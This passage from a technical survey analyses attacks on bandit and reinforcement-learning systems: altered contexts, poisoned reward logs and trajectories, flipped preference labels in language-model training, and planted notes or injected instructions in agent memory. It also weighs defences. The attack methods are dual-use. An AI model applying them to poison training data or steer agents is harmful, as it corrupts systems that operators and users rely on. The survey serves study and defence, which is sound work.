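The experiments also give the attacker unusually direct access to the features. For both real datasets, these came from factorising a table of ratings into a short list of numbers for each user or item, and the attacker multiplied the resulting numbers. Someone who can only edit a browsing history would have to find edits that produce the same change after the site processes the history.

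### One infected visitor

Sites normally encrypt and authenticate their traffic, so Garcelon and colleagues consider an attacker who controls all of it less realistic than malware on one visitor's device. On each of her visits, the malware adds a change $y$ to her true context $x^\dagger$. The change should be as small as possible while still making LinUCB choose a target arm. Write $U_a(x)$ for LinUCB's optimistic score of arm $a$ in context $x$. The attacker then has to solve

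$$\min_y\|y\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{a\notin A^\dagger}U_a(x^\dagger+y)+\xi\;\le\;\max_{a\in A^\dagger}U_a(x^\dagger+y),$$

where $\xi>0$ is a safety margin.

This problem is hard to solve quickly because it is not convex. In a convex problem, the point halfway between two permitted solutions is also permitted, and fast solvers rely on that. Suppose contexts are single numbers and the target is a new article with an estimate of 0 and a wide confidence interval. Its optimistic score is equally high at $x=1$ and $x=-1$, because LinUCB has too little data to determine the sign of the article's coefficient. If the other articles score near 0 in both contexts, LinUCB chooses the target in either one. At the halfway point, $x=0$, every article scores 0 and the attack fails.

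Sometimes no change to the profile works. Each article can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, with its two coefficients for football and pensions as coordinates. LinUCB only has estimates of these points, so it surrounds each estimate with an ellipse, which is the article's confidence set. The convex hull of the non-target articles' ellipses is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the attack is possible exactly when part of a target article's ellipse lies outside this hull.

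Suppose LinUCB has learned enough for the ellipses to shrink to points. The non-target articles are a football story at $(0.9, 0.1)$, an annuity guide at $(0.1, 0.9)$ and a weather report at $(0.1, 0.1)$. An attacker can't promote a news digest at $(0.3, 0.3)$ with any profile. The digest's coefficients are a quarter of the football story's plus a quarter of the annuity guide's plus half of the weather report's. Its score is therefore a weighted average of the other three scores and can't exceed the largest of them.

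An article on footballers' pensions at $(0.6, 0.6)$ lies outside the band. A football fan with the true profile $(1, 0)$ would see the football story, which scores 0.9, while the pensions article scores 0.6. If the malware changes her profile to $(0.5, 0.5)$, the football story and the annuity guide each score 0.5, and she sees the pensions article, which still scores 0.6.

The visitor's true profile doesn't appear in the convex-hull condition, because $y$ can be any vector. So if the attack is possible for one visitor at a given moment, it is possible for all of them, and only the size of the change differs. This partly answers a reviewer who doubted that an attacker could control several users at once. However, each false visit adds a record that moves the ellipses. Garcelon and colleagues show that without an attack, a target that is best for some regular visitors satisfies the condition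 in all but about $\sqrt T$ rounds. They can't guarantee this under attack, because the target's ellipse may no longer contain its true coefficients.

The condition also overstates what an attacker can do, because it assumes that the attacker can choose any vector. Suppose the target is the weather report, competing with the football story, the annuity guide and the article on footballers' pensions. The report lies outside their band, so the attack is feasible according to the theorem, but the report wins only with a profile such as $(-1,-1)$. If the site accepts only interests of zero or more, the attack is impossible. Anyone who uses the condition to judge a real system should therefore also check which profiles the system accepts.

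Garcelon and colleagues also give a faster, convex version of the problem that replaces the target arm's optimistic score with its estimated reward. Any solution still makes LinUCB choose the target arm, since the optimistic score is at least as high as the estimate. But the estimate must lie outside the band, so this version misses some attacks that would work. For Thompson sampling, the attacker can only require a high probability of success, here 95%. The exact probability has no usable formula, so the attacker limits the chance that each non-target arm beats the target and divides the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among those arms.

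In the experiments, 100 users visited equally often, and the malware controlled one of them. The attacker tried to promote the worst arm for that user. The table gives the success rates.

| Algorithm and method | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, no attack | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.39% |
| LinUCB, convex version | 13.76% | 97.81% | 4.09% |
| LinUCB, full problem | 88.30% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
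| Thompson sampling, no attack | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Thompson sampling, convex version | 18.21% | 80.48% | 5.56% |

Against ε-greedy, which adds no bonus for uncertainty, the attack succeeded at least 99.95% of the time on every dataset.

Garcelon and colleagues attribute the good results of the convex version on Jester to the positions of its arms, only 5% of which lie inside the convex hull of the others, compared with 8% on MovieLens and 20% on the synthetic data. But the gap between 5% and 8% seems too small to explain a drop from 98% to 4%. On MovieLens the full problem almost always had a solution, which suggests that the target's ellipse usually extended outside the band while its centre lay inside. If so, most of the attacker's opportunities there came from LinUCB's uncertainty bonus.

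The total change this attack must make to the contexts grows in proportion to $T$. Malware on one device has to falsify the profile on nearly every visit, because LinUCB will choose according to the visitor's true profile as soon as it receives it. The scaling attack can mostly stop once LinUCB has learned to rate the target best for everyone.

### Neural bandits whose parameters the attacker can't read

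All of these attacks use LinUCB's linear model and its current parameters. Neural bandits replace the linear model with a neural network, so scores no longer grow in proportion to the context, and scaling the context can change which arm the bandit chooses. Research on altered contexts has been sparse. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024), which studies arms that act in their own interest, cites only one earlier study of adversarially altered contexts. Telikani and Gandomi have since attacked neural bandits without reading their rewards or parameters.

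The attacker first builds a substitute for the victim. Every 100 rounds, they train a network on up to 400 recent pairs of contexts and choices, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would make the observed choices likely. The network estimates a reward and an uncertainty for each arm, much as the victim does. When the attacker decides to act, they target the arm with the lowest estimated reward. They then follow the network's gradients to adjust the contexts in small steps, making the substitute more likely to choose that arm. No number in a context may change by more than 0.3. If the substitute is accurate, the same change leads the victim to choose the target arm.

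The tests ran for 5,000 rounds on restaurant ratings from Yelp, film ratings from MovieLens, and Disin, a collection of real and fake news articles. In each round the victim chose among ten items. One item gave a reward of 1, and the rest gave 0. The rewarded item was a poorly rated restaurant or film, or a fake news article. The attacker altered at most 200 rounds, or 4%.

On Yelp, the attack succeeded in 78.8% of attempts against NeuralUCB, a neural counterpart of LinUCB, and in 66.0% against NeuralTS, which uses Thompson sampling. Randomness again helped the victim, though much less than on Garcelon and colleagues' synthetic data. The success rate was 58.2% against the robust algorithm of Ding and colleagues and 53.4% against R-NeuralUCB, another robust algorithm. Qi, Ban and colleagues designed R-NeuralUCB in *Robust Neural Contextual Bandit against Adversarial Corruptions* to withstand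 corrupted rewards, not altered contexts.

Telikani and Gandomi report a regret of 673 for R-NeuralUCB after 200 attacks, and describe their attack as 2.8 times as effective as earlier ones. Each round can add at most 1 to the regret, so the attacked rounds contributed at most 200. The rest came from rounds that the attacker left alone, through corrupted records or ordinary learning.

The figure of 2.8 depends on the choice of experiment. In a test of different budgets on Yelp, 200 attacks produced a regret of 393, compared with 231 for the strongest earlier attack, a ratio of 1.7. A comparison across all three datasets gives 624, compared with 209 for a different earlier attack, a ratio of 3.0. The regret for the same victim, dataset and budget ranges from 393 to 684 between experiments.

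The earlier attacks were also built for other tasks. *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) alters the victim's actions, and *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) alters rewards in stored logs. Two more came from research on image classifiers and graph neural networks. The version of Garcelon and colleagues' attack in the comparison estimated gradients from repeated queries, which is neither their scaling attack nor their single-visitor method. The ratios therefore show that attacks designed for other settings transfer badly to neural bandits, but they aren't a fair ranking of the methods.

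Telikani and Gandomi's tests that change one part of their own attack at a time are more informative. These are the results for R-NeuralUCB on Yelp.

| Version of the attack | Victim's regret |
|---|---|
| Full attack, 200 rounds | 673 |
| True rewards instead of inferred ones | 628 |
| 200 rounds chosen at random | 289 |
| Random changes to the contexts | 134 |
| Attack in all 5,000 rounds | 721 |

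Giving the attacker the true rewards made no clear difference, since results varied by about 50 between runs. Keeping the rewards secret would therefore have done little to protect this victim. Which rounds were attacked mattered far more. The attacker favoured rounds in which the substitute predicted that an attack would probably succeed and cause a large loss, and attacking 200 such rounds did 93% as much damage as attacking every round.

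Telikani and Gandomi also state a lower bound on the victim's regret, but its central condition appears to be reversed. They assume that changing a context by at most $\varepsilon$ changes any arm's expected reward by at most $L_h\varepsilon$. They treat a round as open to attack when the best arm's true reward exceeds the target's by more than $2L_h\varepsilon$. Suppose the two rewards are 0.9 and 0.1 and the attacker can shift each by up to 0.3. The best arm still looks worth at least 0.6 and the target at most 0.4, so a victim with accurate estimates picks the best arm. Such a victim is therefore safe in the rounds they treat as open to attack.

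## Altering stored logs, training trajectories and agent memory

An attacker who can edit the stored log has more time than one who alters live contexts, which has to be done before each choice, and already knows how every visit turned out. Ma and colleagues point out that news sites often update their recommendation policy in batches, for example overnight, so an intruder may have hours to alter the day's log before the site uses it to update the policy. Every choice until the next update then depends on the altered log.

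### Changing the rewards in a bandit log

In Ma and colleagues' attack, the intruder wants visitors with a chosen profile $x^*$ to see a chosen article $a^*$. For each article $a$, the log contains a matrix $X_a$ of past contexts and a list $y_a$ of rewards, and the attacker adds changes $\Delta_a$ to the rewards. If $w_a$ is the article's uncertainty bonus for profile $x^*$, the attacker solves

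$$\min_{\Delta}\sum_a\|\Delta_a\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x^{*\top}\hat\theta_{a^*}+w_{a^*}\ge x^{*\top}\hat\theta_a+w_a+\epsilon\quad\text{for all }a\ne a^*,$$

where $\hat\theta_a=A_a^{-1}X_a^\top(y_a+\Delta_a)$ and $\epsilon$ is a small safety margin. The rewards enter the estimates linearly and don't affect the bonuses at all, so standard solvers find the best attack quickly.

The problem has a solution unless some competitor has a larger bonus than the target and the log contains no information about $x^*$ for either of them. Both estimates for $x^*$ are then zero whatever the rewards. A larger log leaves fewer such gaps, so collecting more data makes more profiles open to attack.

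Ma and colleagues tested the attack on 8,000 logged visits to Yahoo!'s front page, with 20 articles. To promote the worst article for a profile, the attacker had to flip 82 rewards for the most common profile, 9 for a less common one and 19 for the rarest. Every flip turned a non-click on the target article into a click. The 82 flips changed only 1% of the log, but the reported sizes of the changes imply that the log contained about 250 clicks, so these flips raised the number of clicks by about a third. An operator who monitors click totals could notice the increase.

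The attack also changed what other visitors saw. On later traffic, 54% of visits would have received a different article after the attack on the most common profile, and 50% after the attack on the rarest. The attack on the remaining profile would have changed the article for only 7.5% of visits, which is much easier to miss.

### One altered context

Suppose an attacker can alter the contexts in a log covering two articles, a match report and an interview. Each context is one number, the visitor's interest in sport relative to the average, so it can be negative. Before the attack, the log contains nine visits for each article, all by visitors with a context of 1. The match report got six clicks and the interview got five. With a ridge penalty of 1, the estimates are $6/10=0.6$ and $5/10=0.5$. The bonuses are equal, so LinUCB shows the match report to the next visitor with a context of 1.

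Erasing one of the match report's clicks would only produce a tie at 0.5. If the attacker instead leaves the click alone and changes the context in that row from 1 to $z$, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\theta(z)=\frac{5+z}{9+z^2}.$$

With $z=3$ the estimate falls to 0.44, and LinUCB switches to the interview. The match report's bonus also shrinks, so exploration doesn't restore the original choice. Setting $z=-1$ lowers the estimate to 0.4 and also makes LinUCB switch to the interview. Halfway between these values is the true context, $z=1$, where the match report stays ahead. Going by the estimates alone, the attack works for $z$ below −0.41 or above 2.41 and fails in between.

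Like the single-visitor attack on live contexts, this problem is therefore not convex, which makes the best attack harder to compute. Ma and colleagues warn that the problem can become combinatorial when the attacker can add and remove rows. This difficulty offers a defender little protection, because an attacker needs only one change that works, and in the example two guesses are enough to find one.

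### Adding false records before launch

Many attackers can't edit genuine records but can add false ones. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) cites Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in exchange for five-star reviews. The paper studies a bandit algorithm without contexts that starts from a stored log and then receives only genuine feedback.

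False praise and false criticism age differently in such a system. Once the algorithm favours the target, genuine ratings accumulate and dilute the false praise. To keep the target's average raised by $\rho$ over $T$ rounds, the attacker needs about $T\rho/R$ false top ratings, where $R$ is the range of the scale. False criticism of a competitor doesn't fade, because the algorithm no longer tries that arm. With $K$ arms and noise of scale $\sigma$, the total number of false records is roughly

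$$C(\rho)\approx\frac{T\rho}{R}+\frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^2}.$$

The second term counts the bottom ratings needed to shrink every competitor's uncertainty bonus below $\rho$. The formula applies when the target's true reward is close to the lowest possible. At the value of $\rho$ that requires the fewest false records, two thirds of them are high ratings for the target and one third are low ratings for its competitors. Zeng and colleagues prove that any attack using close to the minimum number of false records must have this split.

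The number of false records needed grows more slowly than $T$, but it is still large. For 10 arms, a million rounds, rewards of 0 or 1 and $\sigma=0.5$, the formula gives about 124,000. With five genuine records per arm, as in the clean log of Zeng and colleagues' film-rating experiments, the false records would outnumber the genuine ones by about 2,500 to one, and any audit of the log would reveal them. Promoting a better target takes far fewer. If the genuine log already shows that the target earns at least 0.5, about 1,100 false records are enough, almost all of them against competitors.

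*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025), an earlier study of false records, leaves contextual bandits as an open problem, where the attacker could choose a false context as well as a false reward for each added record.

### Which part of a trajectory does most harm?

Offline reinforcement learning trains on stored steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023), Yang, Zhong and colleagues altered each of these four parts separately in 30% of the steps stored for three simulated robots. Random corruption added noise of up to one standard deviation. For adversarial corruption, they reversed the sign of rewards and chose noise for the other three parts that made a trained value function's estimates as low as possible.

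Implicit Q-learning (IQL) held up best. It estimates the return from each recorded action and then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that did better than expected. The table shows scores averaged over the three robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Robust IQL is Yang and colleagues' improved version.

| Altered part | IQL, random | Robust IQL, random | IQL, adversarial | Robust IQL, adversarial |
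|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Action | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Reward | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next state | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |

False next states did the most damage to IQL. Yang and colleagues call this corruption of the dynamics, but an attacker does it by falsifying a stored observation. False rewards did much less harm, even when their signs were reversed in 30% of the records. Securing only the reward column would therefore leave out the columns where false data does more damage.

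A false next state matters so much because IQL learns from the target $r+\gamma V(s')$. If the stored $s'$ is wrong, the target can be far off, and a squared loss gives large errors disproportionate weight. Robust IQL replaces the squared loss with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors. With the threshold set at 1, an error of 10 adds 9.5 to the loss instead of 50. Robust IQL also rescales the observations and trains several value functions, relying less on records where they disagree.

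These changes recover most of the loss from false next states but little of the loss from randomly altered states. When states are altered, the policy learns to pair the false state with the action that suited the true one, and limiting the size of value errors doesn't correct this.

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much return IQL loses to corruption. The relevant term is

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}},$$

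where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\zeta$ the total corruption, $N$ the number of records and $M\ge1$ a measure of how well the data cover the actions that matter. The term shrinks with more data only if the corruption grows more slowly than the dataset. If an attacker always alters 30% of the records, it doesn't shrink. The constants are also severe. With $\gamma=0.99$, the term reaches the largest possible return once $M\zeta/N$ is 0.000025, so the bound says nothing about the experiments in the table.

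The experiments altered states and next states independently, which an operator with complete trajectories could easily detect by checking whether the next state in each record matches the state in the following one. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), which attacks learned models that predict a robot's next state, describes a version that changes both copies of a state to match. Poisoning only 1% or 5% of the fine-tuning records still lowered the return noticeably.

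### Repairing the data or distrusting it

Decision Transformer predicts the next action from recent states and actions and the return still to be earned, without estimating values. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, tested it on small datasets with 30% of the records altered. Under adversarial corruption, its average score was 48.4 with false states, 54.7 with false rewards and only 22.1 with false actions. The model is trained to reproduce the recorded actions, so it learns the false ones directly. The most harmful type of corruption therefore depends on how the learner uses each part of the record.

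Xu and colleagues' robust version gives less weight to records that the model predicts badly and replaces actions that look like outliers with the model's predictions. This raised the score under false actions from 22.1 to 45.3. The score under false states rose less, from 48.4 to 56.0. The method doesn't try to correct states because they contain too many numbers.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *ADG* that deleting every false record, and nothing else, doesn't fully restore performance, especially with little data. Deletion breaks trajectories into pieces, and models that learn from sequences then fail. ADG repairs the records instead. One diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, estimates how noisy each record is. A second, trained on the records that look clean, reconstructs the others from the surrounding steps.

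With randomly altered states, this repair raised IQL's average score from 24.9 to 37.4 and Decision Transformer's from 45.0 to 58.3. Xu and colleagues' robust version of Decision Transformer scored 51.9 on the altered data, lower than the ordinary version on repaired data. But on one task, in which a robot hand uses a hammer, repair lowered the robust version's score under adversarial corruption from 116.6 to 93.4.

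ADG's detector detects noise, and the adversarial corruption in these tests targeted a value function, not the detector. An attacker who replaces a state with a plausible one from another trajectory might leave little noise to detect. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) proposes changing the training procedure to favour solutions whose loss barely rises when the model's parameters change slightly. This defence doesn't require identifying false records.

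A defence that helps during offline training can make later exploration less efficient. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that train on a stored dataset and then continue learning from their own experience. The policy acts in the true environment, but the attacker corrupts its experience when the system stores it. Policies trained on corrupted data gave small probabilities to many bad actions. This hardly matters while the policy always takes its most likely action, but it wastes trials once the policy starts to explore. The defence Robust IQL had this problem more severely than ordinary IQL. Making rarely chosen bad actions even less likely during exploration improved performance by about 13.6%.

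Attackers who can only delete data can also do harm. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) tested robot policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. Cutting trajectories short lowered the success rate of policies trained the ordinary way by 6.7 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for noisy actions. Giving less weight to records whose actions had unclear consequences reduced these losses to 3.8 and 2.4 points.

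### Language models: stored preferences

Developers often train language models on stored comparisons in which a person marked one of two answers as better. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analysed what happens when an attacker reverses some of these marks. They studied direct preference optimization, which trains the model on the comparisons without first fitting a reward function, for a simplified model whose preferences are linear in a set of features.

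Write $o=1$ if the person preferred the first answer and $-1$ otherwise, $\Delta\psi$ for the difference between the two answers' features, and $\beta$ for a scaling constant. Let $u$ be the model's current scaled preference for the first answer. The gradient from this comparison is $-o\beta\,\Delta\psi\,\sigma(-ou)$, where $\sigma$ is here the logistic function. Reversing the mark gives $o\beta\,\Delta\psi\,\sigma(ou)$. Since $\sigma(u)+\sigma(-u)=1$, the gradient changes by exactly

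$$o\beta\,\Delta\psi ,$$

whatever the model has learned so far. The attacker must therefore pick comparisons whose fixed shifts add up to cancel the clean gradient $g^\dagger$ at the parameters they want the model to learn.

Deciding whether such a selection exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. However, each shift has length at most $2\beta$, so any exact attack needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ reversals. If $\beta=0.1$ and $g^\dagger$ has length 3, the attacker needs at least 15. Since $g^\dagger$ sums over all comparisons, it usually grows with the dataset, so larger datasets usually require more reversals. In a full neural network, the shift depends on the current parameters, so this calculation doesn't carry over directly.

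### History in the input and saved memory

A model can also learn from its history without changing its parameters. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Decision Transformer's input contained only the last 20 steps, so a false observation would drop out after 20 steps. Other models learn a new task from examples in their input. If such a model received the 18 rows about the match report and the interview and treated them as ridge regression does, the altered row would cause the same wrong choice. Removing that row would restore the correct choice immediately.

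Language-model agents also read tool outputs and retrieved documents, and they can keep saved notes for much longer. They receive all their information as text and may follow an instruction they find in a web page or a saved note, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. A false row in a bandit log can distort an estimate, but it can't introduce an instruction.

Retrieval can also give one false note far more influence than one false row in a log. Suppose an agent has 10,000 notes and reads the three most relevant before each task. A false note that matches the topic closely enough to be retrieved makes up a third of what the agent reads from memory, however many genuine notes it has on other subjects. Adding genuine data would dilute a false rating in a bandit log, but adding genuine notes to the agent's memory helps only if they push the false note out of the top three.

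Provenance checks defend against planted entries in an agent's memory by recording where each entry came from. The agent might use notes from the web as information but require a note from the user before it sends money. The recorded origin has to stay with the content when the agent rewrites it. If an agent summarises a web page and saves the summary, a system that records only who wrote the note will list the agent as the author, and the agent may then trust the web content as if it were its own. Correctly labelled content can also be false, since an attacker may have compromised a trusted source.

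Another defence separates data from instructions. One component plans the steps using only the user's request. A second reads outside text but can return only values in a fixed format, such as a date or an amount, so an instruction hidden in an invoice can't add a step to the plan. A false amount can still pass through, so the agent, like a bandit algorithm, remains exposed to false data. The separation also rules out some useful tasks, such as "do what this email asks", because the plan has to depend on the email.

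### Who can write, and what can be undone

| | Bandit log | Stored trajectories | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to it? | Users can add records; an intruder can edit them | Data collectors, annotators and anyone with access to storage | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads |
| How long does a false entry last? | Until genuine records outweigh it, which may never happen for an arm the algorithm avoids | Through every policy trained on the dataset | A tool output usually lasts for one session; a saved note lasts until someone deletes it |
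| How can the operator remove it? | Subtract the row from the stored sums | Repair or delete it, then retrain | Delete the note and everything derived from it |

An operator who has kept the individual rows can remove a false one from LinUCB exactly. Subtracting its contributions from $A_a$ and $b_a$ gives the estimates the algorithm would have had without it. In the earlier example, removing the altered row leaves the match report with five clicks in eight visits and an estimate of $5/9=0.56$, so LinUCB again ranks it above the interview. An operator who kept only the sums can't do this, because each row's contribution can't be recovered from them.

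The effect of false records can't be subtracted from a trained policy in this way, so the operator has to retrain it, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that deleting the false records first may not be enough. With an agent, the operator also has to trace later notes that drew on the false note. Deleting all these notes doesn't reverse a payment the agent has already made.

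## Finding the worst observations for a trained policy

To measure how much harm false observations can do to a policy with fixed weights, an analyst has to find the most damaging observation for each situation, taking into account the later situations each wrong action leads to. A computer can do this exactly for a policy without memory in a small environment.

### The value of a policy under the strongest attack

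Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in an SA-MDP as a function $\nu$ that maps each true state $s$ to an observation $\nu(s)$ in the permitted set $B(s)$. The victim then takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid\nu(s))$.

The value of the policy under the strongest attack satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\tilde o\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde o)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde V(s')\Big].$$

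This is the Bellman equation for the best policy, except that a minimum over observations replaces the maximum over actions. The attacker can affect the action only by choosing which permitted observation the policy sees, so they have no influence in a state where the policy responds to all permitted observations in the same way.

To solve the equation, the analyst starts from any guess for $\tilde V$, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 100 falls below 1 after at most 459 rounds.

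Zhang and colleagues also give a three-state example that can be solved by hand. In each state the victim either stays or moves, and moving takes it from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 back to 1. It earns 1 for moving in state 1 and for staying in states 2 and 3, and nothing otherwise. Without an attacker, the best policy therefore moves in state 1 and stays in the other two. It earns 1 at every step, so with $\gamma=0.99$ its return is 100 from any state.

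Now let the attacker show any state at any time. Showing state 1 makes the victim move, and showing state 2 or 3 makes it stay. The equations are

$$\begin{aligned}\tilde V(1)&=\min\{1+0.99\,\tilde V(2),\;0.99\,\tilde V(1)\},\\ \tilde V(2)&=\min\{0.99\,\tilde V(3),\;1+0.99\,\tilde V(2)\},\\ \tilde V(3)&=\min\{0.99\,\tilde V(1),\;1+0.99\,\tilde V(3)\},\end{aligned}$$

where the first entry in each pair is the result of moving and the second is the result of staying. Starting from 100 everywhere, the first round gives 99 everywhere, the second 98.01, and so on down to 0. The attack that achieves this shows state 2 when the victim is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. A victim that starts in state 2 moves to state 3, then to state 1, and stays there earning nothing.

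An operator can use the same equations to work out which readings to protect. Suppose the operator can guarantee a true reading in only one of the three states.

| State with a guaranteed reading | Return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 99 | 100 |

Protecting state 1 is the only choice that leaves the victim some reward wherever it starts, because the attacker can no longer trap it there. The attacker can still make the victim cycle through all three states, so the victim earns a reward of 1 every third step. If the victim always starts in state 2, protecting state 2 is far better.

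### The attacker's own decision problem

The equation is solvable because an attacker who faces a fixed policy has an ordinary MDP of their own. From the attacker's side, the victim is just part of the environment. The attacker's actions are the permitted observations, and their reward is the victim's loss:

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\tilde o)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde o)\,p(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \hat r(s,\tilde o)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde o)\,r(s,a).$$

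The standard results on MDPs then apply to the attack. Some attack that uses no randomness or memory is the worst from every starting state, and the attacker can find it with standard algorithms. On a grid of 100 cells where the attacker can report any cell in place of the true one, there are $100^{100}$ different attacks but only 10,000 pairs of a true cell and a reported one. The algorithms work through the pairs instead of listing every attack.

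McMahan and colleagues extended this construction from false observations to all four points of attack, so their attacker moves up to four times per time step. The state of the attacker's MDP is what the attacker knows before each move. For example, just before altering an action, the attacker knows the state, the observation and the victim's chosen action. The attacker receives its reward $g$ only at the last of the four moves, and each move is discounted by $\gamma^{1/4}$ so that a whole step is discounted by $\gamma$.

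If there are finitely many possible rewards, this MDP has at most about $|S||O||A||R|$ states, where the factors are the numbers of states, observations, actions and rewards in the original problem. Its size and the time needed to compute the best attack are therefore polynomial in the size of the original problem. If the attacker can't alter rewards, the number of possible rewards doesn't have to be finite.

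An attacker who doesn't know the environment or the policy can learn the attack by trial and error, in a number of trials that is also polynomial. The attacker needs to see the true state and to practise on victims that all follow the same policy. The second condition is easy to meet for a mass-produced robot, since the attacker can buy one.

McMahan and colleagues used this method to compute the attacks on the lava grid described earlier. Each attack is the worst of its kind for that policy, so no other choice of false positions could push the return below −100. Altered actions lowered the return further, to −160, because an attacker who controls the actions can choose any move, whereas a false position can only trigger a move that the policy makes at some permitted position. These losses apply only to that policy, and a victim that expects attacks in those regions can take another route.

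### Large environments and victims that remember

An algorithm whose complexity is polynomial in the number of states can still be impractical when the states are images, because there are so many possible images. One solution is to describe states by a limited number of features. Here, an environment is linear if the probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the inner product of a feature vector for $(s,a)$ and another vector for $s'$, with rewards and observations described in the same way. The complexity of algorithms for such environments depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

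The attacker's MDP in the two formulas above doesn't keep this structure, because it multiplies the policy by the transition probabilities, and if both are linear, their product is quadratic. McMahan and colleagues' split into four moves avoids the product, since each move involves either the policy or the transition probabilities, but not both. They prove that with this split, if the environment and the policy are both linear, the attacker's MDP is too, and it has at most one more feature than whichever of them has more. For example, if the policy has 10 features and the environment has 30, the attacker's MDP has at most 31.

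The attacker must still search the permitted observations at each step. If the attacker can raise or lower each pixel of an 84 × 84 image by one shade of grey, or leave it alone, there are $3^{7056}$ permitted images. No one can check them all, so attacks on policies that take images as input rely on gradients or trained networks and may miss the worst image.

The worst observations are also harder to find when the victim's choice depends on earlier ones, because the attacker's state must then include whatever the victim remembers. McMahan and colleagues show that the problem can still be solved in time polynomial in the size of the policy when it is written out as a table with one row for each history. But with 100 possible observations, that table needs a million rows for a victim that remembers the last three, and $10^{40}$ for one that remembers the last 20, the length of Decision Transformer's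 input in the tests described earlier.

The size of the attacker's problem depends on how many different memories the victim can have, not on how far back they reach. The agent in the tiger problem listens until one side leads by two reports, so before it opens a door, its memory is either a lead of one to the left, a lead of one to the right, or no lead. Combined with the tiger's true side, this gives the attacker six states, however long the agent has been listening. The attacker can easily track this memory because they know every report the agent received.

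### From changing one action to planning ahead

Researchers attacked trained policies before they had this theory. Huang and colleagues (2017) were among the first. They attacked policies that play Atari games, using the gradient of the victim's network to shift the pixels of each image slightly and make the victim's preferred action less likely. Lin and colleagues (2017) attacked only when the gap between the victim's best and worst actions was large. They also used a model that predicts future images to lure the victim towards a chosen state.

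Most of these early attacks were designed to change the next action without considering where the new action would lead. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a small grid to show how this can fail. One cell gives a reward of 1, another gives −1, and the victim must take the same step to the right to reach either one. Under its normal policy, the victim takes that step on the way to the reward. An attack that disturbs every action prevents the step, so the victim misses the reward but also avoids the penalty. The most damaging attack allows the step and then misdirects the victim to the penalty.

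An attacker has to choose which action to induce as well as when to attack. One who only pushes the victim away from its preferred action doesn't control which action replaces it, and the replacement may be harmless. The worst-case equation handles both choices together because the term $\gamma\tilde V(s')$ accounts for future harm.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) turned the attacker's MDP into a practical attack. A neural network receives the true state and outputs a change to the observation, which a final step trims to fit the permitted set. The victim acts on the altered observation, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the attacker's network with the negative of the victim's reward. The attacker needs to run the victim many times but doesn't need its gradients or parameters.

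The attack was tested on four simulated robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward. The one-step attack in the table picks the observation that changes the victim's choice of action the most. The table gives average returns over 50 runs.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | One-step attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
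| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |

Random noise of the same size did little harm to Ant, so a test with random sensor errors would have made this policy look almost safe. An earlier attack that estimates the victim's future rewards reduced Ant's reward to 268 and HalfCheetah's to 489, leaving both robots almost stationary. The learned attack made them run backwards.

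This weakness can also occur without a neural network. In a second experiment, the victim's policy was an exact table for a small grid with a target and several traps, and the attacker could shift the reported position by one cell. The attacker still repeatedly steered the victim into a trap. A network that reads its input more reliably wouldn't have helped, because the policy itself was unsafe if the position could be wrong by one cell.

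### How close a learned attack comes to the worst case

Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks in their attack's name because a trained network only approximates the solution to the attacker's MDP. The policy's return under this attack is an upper bound on its true worst-case return, and a better attack may lower the return further.

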